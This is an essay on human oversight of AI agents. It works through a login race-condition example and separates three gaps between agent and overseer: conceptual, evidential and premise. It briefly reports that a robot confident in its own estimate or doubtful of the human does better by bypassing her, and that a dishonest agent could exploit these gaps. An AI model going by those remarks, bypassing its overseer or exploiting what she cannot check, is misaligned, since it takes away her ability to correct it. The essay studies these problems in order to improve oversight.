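# Missing concepts, uninspectable evidence and unstated premises: three gaps between an AI agent and its overseer

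## An agent that asks, and an overseer who has to answer

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as editing files, running programs, sending messages and moving money. Many proposals for keeping agents safe let an overseer, who may be one person or a group, approve, correct or stop these actions. This arrangement is easiest to defend when the overseer knows at least as much about the matter as the agent does. It is harder to defend when the agent knows more, because the overseer then has to decide a question that the agent can already partly answer.

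Suppose a chief executive with no technical training oversees a coding agent at her company. The agent finds a hidden fault in the login system and asks her permission to shut down logins for an evening to repair it. Whether she should agree depends on how bad the fault is, and only the agent has examined it. She may lack a concept she needs to follow the agent's argument, she may be unable to inspect the evidence, or the agent may have left out a premise she could easily have judged.

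AI safety researchers have a well-developed theory of why an agent should ask its overseer questions, but they have written much less about how the overseer should answer them.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the problem to a game between a robot and a human. The robot has one plan. It can carry the plan out immediately, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to let it proceed or press the off switch. The plan is worth U to the human, which may be positive or negative, and switching off is worth zero. The robot aims to maximise value for the human but has only a probability distribution over U. In the basic version, the human knows U and lets the plan proceed exactly when U is not negative.

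Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the robot assigns a 70% chance to the plan being worth +10 and a 30% chance to its being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 7, because the human lets the good plan through and blocks the bad one. Asking therefore gains 6 over the best alternative. In general the gain is

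Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0),

where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this gain is never negative, and that it is strictly positive whenever the robot gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. They compare it to the standard result that free information cannot hurt a decision-maker. The human's answer reveals the sign of U.

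All of the gain from waiting comes from what the human knows. If she approved half of all plans regardless of merit, waiting in the example would be worth 0.5, less than the 1 from acting. More generally, if the human's choice does not depend on U, waiting can never beat the better of acting and switching off.

Between these extremes the authors place a human who makes mistakes. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from asking becomes

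Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π′ measures how steeply the human's probability of approving rises as the plan gets better, and Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. If her approval does not depend on how good the plan is, π′ is zero, so the left-hand term vanishes and what remains is at most zero. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the passenger should not be given an off switch.

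Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute the toddler's trouble to limited reasoning capacity, and in their mathematical version the human errs mostly when little is at stake. The chief executive reasons well, but she may still get the most consequential decision of the year wrong because she does not know how much is at stake. A footnote in their paper does mention unequal information, but there the robot lacks a key fact and chooses a course that the human knows to be disastrous. Later versions of the game let the human see only part of the situation.

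One of their results should worry anyone who plans to rely on a well-informed agent to ask. If the robot is certain of U, waiting for the human is optimal only when she decides rationally. If it doubts her judgement, it does better, by its own estimate, to bypass her. Designers cannot fix this by making the robot doubt everything, because a robot that is too uncertain about what people want becomes ineffective.

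### Handing the decision to a mentor

In another line of work, the agent asks the human for an action instead of a verdict. In mentor deference, an uncertain agent lets a trusted human, the mentor, choose its next step.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem called "Heaven or Hell" that shows why an agent might need to ask for help. The agent must choose between two actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in the agent's experience distinguishes them. Trying one doesn't help, because the agent can't go back. Without outside guidance or some further assumption, no learning method can guarantee a good outcome.

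Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that assumes the worst. The agent starts with a large collection of world-models, each a complete hypothesis about how the environment responds to actions and gives rewards, and assigns a probability to each. It updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule as it gains experience. To choose an action, it takes the models in order from the most probable down until they cover a set share of its total belief, say 95%. It then looks for the policy with the highest worst-case score across those models.

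The agent also holds hypotheses about how the mentor behaves. At every step it draws one world-model and one mentor-model at random, in proportion to their probabilities, and computes how well that mentor would do in that world. The mentor takes the step if the result exceeds the agent's own worst-case figure by more than a random margin, or if that figure is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's, while the probability that the agent calls on the mentor falls to zero. Their safety theorem covers events that have never happened, including ones the designers cannot describe. For any such event within a chosen class of computational difficulty, designers can set the agent's pessimism high enough that, with probability as close to one as they like, the agent never causes the event before the mentor does.

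The argument uses an imagined copy of the true world that behaves identically until the event occurs and pays zero reward forever after. Until then, no observation can distinguish the copy from the original, so their probabilities stay in fixed proportion. A sufficiently pessimistic agent always has the copy among the models it considers, and under the copy any action that sets off the event is worth nothing. The agent therefore picks another action, or calls the mentor if every option is worth nothing. The chance that this protection ever fails is at most (1 − β)/w, where β is the share of belief the agent covers and w is the probability it initially gave the copy. If w is one in a million, keeping the failure rate under 1% takes a β of about 0.99999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long opening period of mentor-led actions could raise w substantially in practice.

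The proofs assume that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's actual policy, and that observed rewards stay above some positive minimum. The performance results hold in the limit and don't bound how long the agent takes to catch up. Nobody could run the agent as defined, except with very simple model classes. Safety also depends on the mentor, because a catastrophe is shown to be unlikely only if the mentor would never cause it.

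Plaut and colleagues derive rates instead of limits, under different assumptions. Their agent measures how far its present situation is from those in which it has already asked for help. If the distance is too great, the mentor demonstrates the action they would take, and the agent takes it. Regret is the total reward by which the agent falls short of a mentor who started from the same place. Both regret and the number of requests for help grow more slowly than the number of steps, even if the mentor is far from optimal. These results assume that what was safe in one situation is probably safe in a similar one, that the agent has a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations and fully observes the environment, and that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set. The rates are also weak. When it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the bound on requests over T steps grows as T to the power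 21/22, which is roughly half a million requests in a million steps, ignoring constants. Plaut and colleagues describe the bounds as only barely sublinear when the description is long.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, April 2026) describes a simpler variant of the pessimistic agent. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward as low as −L is possible, where L is large. Once it expects rewards near 1, it has little to gain from trying something new and a great deal to lose, hence the title. Most of the time the agent follows a policy that maximises expected reward, but a mentor takes over whenever the agent's forecast drops to −1 or below. Mentors also take over at random for periods of exploration, which become rarer over time.

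Ebtekar and Cohen prove sublinear regret relative to the best of several mentors. This means that at all but a vanishing fraction of steps, the agent's prospects match or exceed those of the best mentor put in the same position. This standard is more forgiving than the one Plaut and colleagues use, because it takes the agent's past mistakes as given. They also prove that if L is large enough, the optimizing policy does not trigger any given low-complexity event until a mentor has triggered it. An event's complexity is the length of the shortest program that can recognise it, and each extra bit doubles the L required. A larger L also loosens the performance bound, so protecting against events that are harder to describe weakens the guarantee on how well the agent learns. The agent is not computable, and the paper reports no experiments.

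### What the mentor does not know

Mentor deference is appealing mainly because it requires little of the human. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that their mentors need only know a safe action, without having to recognise every catastrophic one. Cohen and Hutter warn against the more demanding arrangement of having a person watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. That person may fail to recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they could be trusted never to stumble into it on their own.

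But in these models the agent asks for help without explaining anything, and the mentor responds by acting, not by judging the agent's reasons. In Cohen and Hutter's formal setting, the mentor's choice can depend on the whole history of actions and observations, which rules out cases where the agent has seen evidence that the mentor has not. If the mentor fails to understand something, the only effect is that the mentor chooses worse actions, which lowers its own performance and therefore the standard the agent has to meet.

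The agent can still outperform the mentor. In a toy example of Cohen and Hutter's, heads pays 1, tails pays 1/2 and the mentor flips a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They also expect, on informal grounds, that a highly pessimistic agent would outdo a human by exploiting real patterns that people overlook. But the agent would only act on these patterns, and the human would learn nothing about them. When the better course of action is itself unprecedented, the guarantees work against it. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that their agent cannot tell good novelty from bad, and that it may be unable to achieve results its mentors cannot. They suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, with formal verification to establish that these are safe, but they do not propose informing the existing mentors.

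If the chief executive is the mentor, an agent that is pessimistic enough will not shut down the logins unprompted, because her company has never done so on purpose. It leaves the next decision to her. She knows of no reason to shut anything down, so she carries on as before and the fault remains. Every theorem holds and the agent has done as well as its mentor, even though it knew better than she did what to do all along.

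To be useful here, an agent has to propose its own plan and ask the overseer to judge it. This puts her back in the position of the human in the off-switch game, but without the knowledge of U that made asking the human worthwhile there.

### Inferential distance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on reasoning and AI, uses the term "inferential distance" for the kind of gap that separates the overseer from the agent. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), he claims that people systematically underestimate how many steps lie between what a listener already accepts and the conclusion they want the listener to reach. They go one step back when they need to go two or more. A biologist can defend evolution to a physicist by calling it the simplest explanation, because physicists have learned to give that phrase great weight. To someone without that background, it sounds like a mildly interesting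 remark. Yudkowsky adds that listeners tend to think someone who makes a claim without visible support is a liar or an idiot.

Yudkowsky traces the habit to life in hunter-gatherer bands of at most 200 people, where everyone shared all background knowledge. In his example, only the person who discovers a new oasis knows where it is, but a single sentence is enough to tell the band because everyone already knows what an oasis is and why they would want water. He gives no data for this origin, but it isn't needed to support his practical advice that a clear argument starts from what the audience already knows or accepts.

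In the oasis example, the location is a private fact and the idea of an oasis is a shared concept, but Yudkowsky counts both in the same unit, the inferential step. The reference entry on LessWrong, the online forum where the term is in common use, likewise defines inferential distance as the "amount of steps or concepts" that one person must share before the other can take in the point at issue. Neither Yudkowsky nor the entry sorts the steps by kind or deals with proof. The oasis example hardly calls for proof, since a doubter can walk over and look, but the chief executive cannot check a fault in a login system that way. Saying that she is five steps from the agent's conclusion leaves open whether she needs a lesson, a way to check the evidence, or one sentence that the agent left out.

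## The three gaps and how to tell them apart

The login case adapts an example from *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026). In the original, the agent proposes to rewrite part of the login system, then finds a race condition in the code that the rewrite would expose, making logins fail intermittently when traffic is heavy. A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. Suppose two customers log in at almost the same instant. The program makes two copies of the list of logged-in customers, adds one name to each copy and saves both. The copy it saves last overwrites the other, so one customer is logged out. If the customers log in a minute apart, both stay logged in.

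The chief executive's situation is slightly different, because the faulty code is already running. Suppose the agent tells her only that the login code contains a race condition and that it wants her permission for the evening's shutdown. She does not know what a race condition is. Even if she did, she could not tell whether the code contains one, because only the agent has read it. The agent has also assumed, in a premise added here to Tong's example, that next week's traffic will be heavy enough to trigger the fault. She could easily judge that premise, perhaps better than the agent, because she knows when the company's next sale begins.

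The conclusion of an agent's argument rests on concepts, evidence and premises. A gap is a concept, piece of evidence or premise that the agent has and the overseer lacks.

| Gap | Definition | In the login case |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual gap | The argument uses a concept the overseer does not have, so she cannot grasp the claim. | What a race condition is |
| Evidential gap | The overseer understands the claim but cannot inspect the evidence the agent has for it. | What the agent found when it read the code |
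| Premise gap | The argument depends on a premise the overseer could understand and judge, but which the agent has not stated. | Next week's traffic will be heavy enough to trigger the fault |

Each gap depends on the overseer and the argument. If the company's head of engineering received the same message, she would know the concept and could read the code, so she would lack only the premise. By definition, a single item can fall into only one gap. An evidential gap requires that the overseer already understand the claim, and a premise gap requires that she could understand the premise if the agent stated it. If she couldn't, the gap is conceptual. One message can still leave all three gaps open, as this one does.

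No single work appears to make this three-way division, which draws on several separate literatures. Developmental psychologists distinguish learning a fact from acquiring a concept, argumentation theorists distinguish the grounds for a claim from the step that connects them to it, and philosophers have examined how understanding differs from mere acceptance. In writing on AI, the closest match is *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which examines whether people could hold a far more capable agent to account. It treats incomprehensibility as a problem that persists "even with full access to the agent's reasoning process". This separates comprehension from access, but the paper concerns reasoning that no human could understand. The chief executive's difficulty is milder, since many programmers understand race conditions even though she doesn't.

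### A test with three questions

If an overseer cannot both restate a claim and apply it to a new instance, the gap is conceptual. If she can do both but cannot check the claim, the gap is evidential. If she accepts the claim but the conclusion follows only with an unstated premise, she faces a premise gap. She may face more than one gap, so after finding one, it is worth supposing it closed and continuing with the remaining tests.

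If asked to restate the claim, the chief executive might say that the login system has a bug. This is true but leaves out that the fault depends on timing. A new case can show what she is missing. Suppose a tester logs in and out a thousand times, one login after another, without a failure. The chief executive would probably find this reassuring, but someone who has the concept would see that it is hardly evidence against the agent's claim, because the fault needs two logins at once. They would also recognise the same kind of fault in the company's stockroom, where two clerks might each reserve the last item on the shelf.

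The new instance is needed because she could repeat a definition without understanding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) reports that, according to several philosophers, people who grasp how things are connected can do things that others cannot. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an engine they have never seen and anticipate how a change in one part will affect the others. Similarly, the philosopher Alison Hills argues that a person can accept on someone's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims are related.

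Sometimes the agent can do without the concept. The chief executive would understand if it told her that some customers will be unable to log in when many people try at once. The overseers in Tong's model never need technical vocabulary. In the paper's main example, a warehouse floor operator supervises a robot that has detected a damaged shelf bracket. She doesn't need to know what a bracket is, because she watches for toppled stacks and blocked aisles, just as the chief executive watches for login failures and complaints. If the plain description contains everything the decision depends on, there is no conceptual gap. The plain description is not enough when the chief executive has to decide something it doesn't settle, such as whether the tester's thousand clean logins are a reason to wait.

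Now suppose she has learned the concept and wants to check the claim. She may have permission to open the file, but she cannot read the code in it. To check the claim, she would need an independent engineer to read the code, or a trial that floods a copy of the system with simultaneous logins. If she has only the agent's word, the gap is evidential.

Even if an engineer confirms the fault, it doesn't follow that logins should go down tonight. The chief executive can look for missing premises by trying to imagine a situation in which the race condition is real and the shutdown is still a mistake. For example, next week might be quiet, so the repair could wait for scheduled maintenance, or an engineer might be able to repair the code while logins stay up. All arguments leave a great deal unsaid, and most of it does no harm because both sides already accept it. The agent needn't mention that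 the company wants its customers to be able to log in. An unstated premise matters when the overseer doesn't have it in mind and would decide differently if it turned out to be false.

### When a gap counts as closed

A gap counts as closed when the overseer's decision changes correctly as the facts change. The chief executive's approval is, by itself, weak evidence that a gap is closed, since she might have approved anything.

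Each gap can be tested by changing different facts. To test the concept, suppose the fault were a slow password check that delays every customer equally, however few are logging in. She should see why a quiet week would then be no reason to postpone the repair. To test the evidence, suppose the code contained a lock that makes each login wait for the one before it, so the race could not occur. She should then refuse the shutdown, which she can do only if she learns of the lock. To test the premise, suppose the company had put off its sale by a month. If she would approve the shutdown in all of these situations, her approval doesn't depend on the things she is there to judge. Her decision should also stay the same when only irrelevant things change, such as the agent's tone or the length of its explanation.

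In the off-switch game, asking the human is worthwhile only if her approval depends on how good the plan is. The criterion for a closed gap applies the same condition to a single decision. "Correctly" means by the overseer's own values, so an agent can't claim to have closed a gap just by talking her into agreeing.

Philosophers have proposed similar conditions for knowledge and understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Emily Sullivan argues that a person knows a traffic light is red only if they would have got the colour right had it been different. Stephen Grimm compares understanding to having a map of causes whose values can vary, where the person can anticipate how changing one value affects the rest. Neither condition includes how confident or satisfied the person feels, and there are good reasons to leave that out. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned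 that an explanation can resolve someone's perplexity and still be scientifically inadequate. Henk de Regt later argued that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil has found that people often believe they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are badly mistaken.

An agent's fluent explanation can create the same illusion in its overseer. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers who supervise software agents, cites research in which information from AI systems confused some users and misled others, making them more inclined to rely on the system when they shouldn't. So an overseer who approves after reading the explanation may be in a worse position than one who admits she doesn't understand it.

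The chief executive can meet the criterion without understanding everything herself. If she follows a competent engineer's advice, and that advice would change with the facts, her decisions will change with them too. She still lacks the concept, but this no longer distorts the decision. But a gap can be closed for some changes in the facts and still open for others. After some accidents, the operator in Tong's warehouse learns that the robot tends to drop loads during high-speed retrievals, without learning anything about shelf mechanics. Her decisions now respond to accidents, but they cannot respond to a bracket that is about to fail for the first time.

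A single decision cannot show whether a gap is closed, because the criterion concerns what the overseer would have done if things had been different. Designers can test her on varied cases in advance and measure how often she is right. They need cases whose answers they already know, which are easier to construct for a login system than for a problem that only the agent has solved.

### Toulmin's data and warrants

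In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin also sorted the parts of an argument by the questions a challenger might ask. In one example, someone claims that Harry is a British subject. The challenger may ask "What have you got to go on?", and the answer supplies data, here that Harry was born in Bermuda. The challenger may accept this and still ask "How do you get there?" More facts of the same kind will not help, because the same question would apply to them. The answer has to be a general statement that justifies the step from the data to the claim, which Toulmin calls a warrant. Here the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject.

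In the login case, the agent claims that logins should go down tonight, and its main datum is the race condition. If the chief executive asks how the agent gets from the datum to the claim, she is looking for a premise gap. Toulmin's scheme helps less with the other two gaps. He notes that a challenger may not accept the data, in which case a preliminary argument must settle them first, but he sets this problem aside. The evidential gap is a version of this problem in which the challenger cannot settle the preliminary argument. His challengers also understand the claims they dispute, so nothing in the scheme corresponds to a conceptual gap.

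Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues against equating unstated premises with warrants, even though Toulmin remarks that people appeal to data explicitly and to warrants implicitly. A premise is something a conclusion follows from, whereas a warrant is a general rule by which it follows. The agent's assumption about next week's traffic concerns a particular fact, so it looks more like a datum that the agent forgot to mention. The warrant would be something like "a fault that will soon keep customers from logging in justifies an evening's shutdown." The agent may leave either unsaid, and the premise gap covers both because one sentence can supply either. The chief executive would judge them differently, though, because she can check the traffic assumption against the sales calendar but has to ask whether she would accept the rule in other cases.

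Hitchcock discusses an argument with the same structure as the agent's: John will not come to the party, because John won't come if Mary is coming. The speaker states the conditional but leaves out the particular fact that Mary is coming. Some critics of Toulmin took such examples to show that nobody can reliably tell data from warrants. Hitchcock answers that a particular statement can serve as a general rule because it is logically equivalent to one. One of the critics, James Freeman, conceded that in a live conversation, asking the arguer can settle the question. That concession is enough for an overseer, since she can ask the agent.

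The chief executive should ask the agent for its unstated premise, because guessing is unreliable. Hitchcock points out that searching for a hidden premise assumes there is exactly one. Take the argument that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal. The unstated rule might cover anything no more dangerous than alcohol, anything no more dangerous than something legal, or marijuana alone. The agent may be relying on a forecast of heavy traffic, or on a rule that it should repair every race condition at once, whatever the traffic. If she guesses the forecast and the agent is relying on the rule, she will check the calendar and learn nothing about its reasoning.

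Other critics said that data and warrants can't be told apart in practice. Hitchcock tested this on 50 arguments drawn at random from the books in a university library, and easily separated the two in 49 of them. This is modest evidence, because he sorted published prose on his own while defending the distinction. Still, it suggests that categories defined by function can be usable even when, as Toulmin admitted, the same sentence can be a datum in one argument and a warrant in another.

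### Whether the categories blur

A similar objection applies to the three gaps, which seem to overlap because what people observe depends on their concepts, and premises are made of concepts. An engineer looking at a server log sees two logins colliding, while the chief executive sees lines of text. It is not obvious that they have the same evidence. The reference entry on LessWrong describes a deeper version of the problem, in which a speaker would have to explain what counts as evidence, and why some kinds are stronger than others, before explaining the evidence for evolution to someone with no background in science.

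Donald Davidson gave the objection its most general form in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1973–74). In his example, a companion sees a ketch sail past and calls it a handsome yawl, a kind of boat that differs from a ketch in the position of a mast. The companion may have misjudged the boat, or may use the word "yawl" differently. We can work out what people mean only by assuming a good deal about what they believe, and vice versa. Davidson concludes that when others think differently from us, no general principle or appeal to evidence can force us to say that the difference lies in their beliefs rather than in their concepts. If the chief executive calls every slow login a race condition, we may be unable to say whether she has the wrong concept or a false belief about slow logins.

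Davidson argued against the idea that people could have radically different conceptual schemes. He allows that local breakdowns in translation can be clear when the two sides understand each other on nearly everything else. The chief executive and the agent share a vast background of customers, evenings, sales and repairs. Even so, his argument rules out any classification that depends on looking into the chief executive's head and finding a concept missing.

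Another way to tell the gaps apart is by what would fix them. If the chief executive lacks the concept, she needs teaching and examples. A signed report from an independent engineer that the code contains a race condition would only give her good evidence for a claim she doesn't understand. If she has the concept but can't see the code, she needs the report, and further explanation of race conditions won't help. If she lacks only the premise about traffic, one sentence stating it is enough, and neither a lesson nor a report will supply it. Someone unsure which gap it is can try a remedy and then put the varied cases to her again.

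A study of children suggests that missing facts and missing concepts call for different remedies. *Specifying the domain-general resources that contribute to conceptual construction* (Tardiff, Bascandziev and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes adding information that a person's present concepts can express from building concepts the person does not yet have. A child who knows about crickets, ears and legs can learn from a sentence that crickets' ears are on their legs. Telling a child that gold is the element with atomic number 79 cannot give them a chemist's knowledge, because they have no concept of an element or an atomic number. The researchers tested 83 five- and six-year-olds on their grasp of life, death and the workings of the body, which takes children years to develop. After controlling for how much the children already knew and how readily they picked up facts, they found that the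 ability to switch between tasks and suppress automatic responses predicted progress, while working memory and reasoning scores did not.

An earlier training study that Tardiff and colleagues cite found a cleaner split. Children's vocabulary predicted how well they learned isolated facts about animals, but not their progress with the biological theory. Switching and suppression predicted progress with the theory, but not fact-learning. The researchers also point to adults with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that leaves language and fact-learning relatively intact. These adults know many facts about animals, yet they do no better than six-year-olds when asked which things are alive.

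This evidence concerns young children replacing one whole way of thinking about living things with another. A chief executive might be able to build the idea of a race condition from ideas she already has, such as two clerks updating one ledger. By the researchers' definition, that could count as learning a fact, much as a child who already has the concept of a tool can learn what a wrench is. So some conceptual gaps may be almost as easy to close as premise gaps. But giving her a definition, unlike telling her a premise, only closes the gap if she can then handle a new instance.

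The remedies also overlap in places. The chief executive could close her evidential gap by learning to program and then reading the code herself. The gap is still evidential by definition, because she already understands the claim and someone else could check it for her without teaching her anything.

### Conflicts of value and doubts about honesty

An overseer may also refuse because she wants something different. Suppose the chief executive understands the fault, has a report confirming it and agrees about the traffic, but would rather risk some failed logins next week than lose tonight's sales. Her decision responds to all the facts, and she may be able to predict what the agent will recommend in each variation of the case. She weighs the outcomes differently, and no lesson, report or extra premise is missing.

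Tong's model keeps the two apart. The human privately knows how much she values each outcome, and the agent privately knows how likely each outcome is if its proposal goes ahead. The value of the proposal is

f(θ, ω) = ⟨O_ω, R_θ⟩,

which means multiplying the probability of each outcome by its value to her and adding up the results. O_ω holds the probabilities and depends on ω, the agent's private knowledge of whether the code is sound. R_θ holds the values and depends on θ, the human's private preferences. Neither side has both parts. What she values is therefore something the agent may need to learn from her, and no amount of explanation to her will fill it in. In Tong's game the human and the agent receive the same reward, so their interests never conflict. Oversight can still fail if she doesn't treat the agent's request as a sign that something is wrong, which means that agents with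 good values can still face these gaps.

Doubt about the agent's honesty is separate from the three gaps. The chief executive may understand the claim and still suspect that the agent wants logins down for some other reason. An honest agent can leave all three gaps open unintentionally, though a dishonest one can exploit any of them. To settle the doubt, she needs evidence about the agent, such as its record on earlier requests. The state of the login code is only indirect evidence of its honesty.

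Distrust does the most damage in an evidential gap, because the agent's report is all the chief executive has. Once the agent has stated a premise about traffic, she can judge it for herself, whether or not she trusts the agent. A concept may also survive distrust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Finnur Dellsén's argument that someone who has grasped how a car engine works still understands it after receiving misleading evidence that their teacher is unreliable. The argument requires that what they learned about the engine is true. If the agent taught the chief executive a false account of race conditions, she could apply it confidently to new cases and be wrong each time.

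## Why a message about an unfamiliar concept tells the overseer little

Before the agent sends its message, the chief executive can be ignorant of the race condition in two ways. She may have thought about faults that appear only when several customers log in at once, but be unsure whether her system has one. Or she may never have thought of such faults. Economists call the second state unawareness. *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* (Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum, 2021) quotes the economist Burkhard Schipper, who describes it as "the lack of conception rather than the lack of information".

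Unlike someone who is unsure about something, someone who is unaware of it doesn't know that he doesn't know. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) gives the example of someone who has a house built and fails to foresee that city regulations forbid a driveway where he wants it. If he were unsure about the rule, he would ring the planning office, but he is unaware of it and has no reason to call.

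Dekel and colleagues also distinguish unawareness from not knowing what a word means. A doctor in the 1940s was unaware of AIDS in that she did not foresee such a disease, but if someone had asked her what AIDS was, she would have known that she couldn't answer. The agent's message puts the chief executive in the position of the doctor who has been asked. She now knows that something called a race condition exists and that she doesn't know what it is, so she can ask. Until someone answers, she can't work out what the message means for tonight's decision.

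### What a report can change

Suppose she considers two possibilities, that the login system works and that it fails in testing, and gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. When she gets a report, she uses Bayes' rule to update them. She multiplies each probability by how probable the report would be if that possibility were true, then rescales the results to add up to one. This moves probability among the possibilities she already has in mind. It cannot add a new one, and it cannot raise one that she holds at zero, because zero times anything is zero.

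Messages work well when the receiver's list is complete. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies a version of the off-switch game in which the human tells the robot which of two risottos she prefers, for example one with 6.5 units of butter over one with 3.5. The robot starts with a probability distribution over the tastes she might have. In the simplest version, each comparison rules out the tastes that conflict with it, and after enough comparisons the robot can predict her choices.

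The chief executive has no entry for a fault that testing misses. If she thinks the agent would be equally likely to mention race conditions whether or not the logins work, the message leaves her at 9 to 1. She might instead file it under the nearest entry she has, "fails in testing", and raise its probability to 0.5. This is worse, because the tests will come back clean if the fault needs heavy traffic. She will then rule out that entry, become certain that the logins work and conclude that the agent raised a false alarm, even though she has followed Bayes' rule correctly at every step.

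### Models of unawareness

Economists usually model uncertainty with a set of states, called a state space. Each state settles every relevant question. An event is a set of states, such as the states in which the logins fail, and a person knows an event if it holds in every state she considers possible. Dekel and colleagues asked whether such a model can describe someone who is unaware of an event.

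Some earlier economists looked for unawareness in people who fail to notice their own ignorance. In one example, a dog barks at human intruders and a cat howls at canine ones. Sherlock Holmes hears neither and concludes that nobody came. Watson also hears neither, but still considers it possible that a human came, a dog came or nobody came. Under a natural definition, Watson is unaware of the human intruder. But the same definition makes him aware of that unawareness, which he could hardly be without having the intruder in mind.

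Dekel and colleagues therefore start from three assumptions about unawareness:

- Someone who is unaware of an event does not know that it has happened, and does not know that she doesn't know.
- She never knows, of any specific event, that she is unaware of it.
- If she is unaware of an event, she is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Suppose the chief executive is unaware of the race condition. By the third assumption, she is unaware of her own unawareness. By the first, she therefore doesn't know that she doesn't know about that unawareness. But by the second, it is true in every state that she doesn't know about it, so she fails to know something that is true in every state. Let U(E) be the set of states in which she is unaware of event E, K(E) the set in which she knows it, and Ω the set of all states. In every state in U(E), she does not know Ω. Standard models assume K(Ω) = Ω, meaning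 that people always know whatever holds in every state. U(E) must then be empty, so nobody in such a model is ever unaware of anything.

Relaxing the model doesn't help much. If we drop that requirement but keep the rule that a person who knows an event also knows whatever it implies, then anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. If we drop both and require only that people know trivial truths about things they are aware of, such as that the logins will fail or they won't, then anyone who is unaware of one thing is unaware of everything and knows nothing.

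Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the use of states in these models as both the analyst's descriptions of the world and the person's own. If the chief executive is unaware of race conditions, the claim that the code contains one should be neither true nor false in the states she considers possible. Researchers disagree about how widely the result applies. *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) distinguishes three notions of awareness and argues that standard state spaces can model two of them but may fail for the third.

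*Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2004) replaces the single state space with many, one for each vocabulary, ordered by how much each vocabulary can express. Suppose there are two facts, whether the login system passes its tests and whether it holds up under load. The richest space has four states, one for each combination. Two poorer spaces, one mentioning only the tests and the other only load, have two states each. The poorest mentions neither fact and has a single blank state. A state's counterpart in a poorer space is what remains after deleting everything the poorer vocabulary cannot express. In the space that mentions only the tests, "passes its tests and fails under load" becomes "passes its tests".

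The states the agent considers possible are in the richest space, and those the chief executive considers possible are in the space that covers only tests. In her space, the actual, faulty system and a sound one correspond to the same state, and "fails under load" is neither true nor false of that state. A report that the system fails under load therefore doesn't help her distinguish between the states she considers possible.

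This model satisfies all three assumptions, and knowledge keeps its usual properties except that a person who doesn't know something knows that she doesn't only if she is aware of it. The model also allows people to have different vocabularies. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, the owner of a firm is aware of a possible lawsuit but unaware of an innovation that would make the firm more valuable, while a potential buyer is aware of the innovation but not the lawsuit. Likewise, the chief executive may have in mind a sale that the agent has never considered.

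In the model, one person can believe that another is unaware of something. The agent can believe that the chief executive is unaware of load, but she cannot believe this about herself. She can ask whether she has overlooked anything, but she cannot ask about load in particular, so the agent has to raise it.

### Reverse Bayesianism

Suppose the agent does raise it, and explains in plain words that the system could pass its tests and still fail when many people log in. The chief executive now has to spread her probability over three possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose that she scale down the old ones in proportion to make room for the new one, keeping the ratios among them. This reverses ordinary learning, in which people rule out some possibilities and scale up the rest in proportion. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from axioms about choice. Under the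 main one, if she preferred one of two plans before the discovery, she should still prefer it afterwards, provided the two plans would turn out equally in all the new possibilities.

Call the weight of the new possibility w. The old probabilities shrink to 0.9 × (1 − w) and 0.1 × (1 − w).

| Possibility | Before | After, for any w | After, if w = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0.90 | 0.90 × (1 − w) | 0.63 |
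| Fails in testing | 0.10 | 0.10 × (1 − w) | 0.07 |
| Passes testing, fails under load | not in mind | w | 0.30 |

The ratio of 0.63 to 0.07 is still 9 to 1. It would also be 9 to 1 if w were 0.01 or 0.90, and her old beliefs give her no reason to choose one value of w over another.

The new possibility changes what she concludes from other evidence. If the tests now come back clean, she rules out "fails in testing" and rescales the remaining probabilities, which puts the chance that the system works at about 0.68 and the chance that it fails under load at about 0.32. When she had only two possibilities in mind, the same clean tests made her certain that the system worked.

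Karni and Vierø acknowledge that their theory does not fix the probability of the new events, but reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't say where a person's starting probabilities come from either. This is a fair defence, but it leaves the chief executive without the number she needs. If the shutdown costs $10,000 in sales and a failure next week would cost $50,000, the shutdown is worthwhile only if w is above 0.2. The explanation lets her form beliefs about what the agent reported, but she still has to judge from the evidence how probable it is, and her answer will depend partly on how credible she finds the report.

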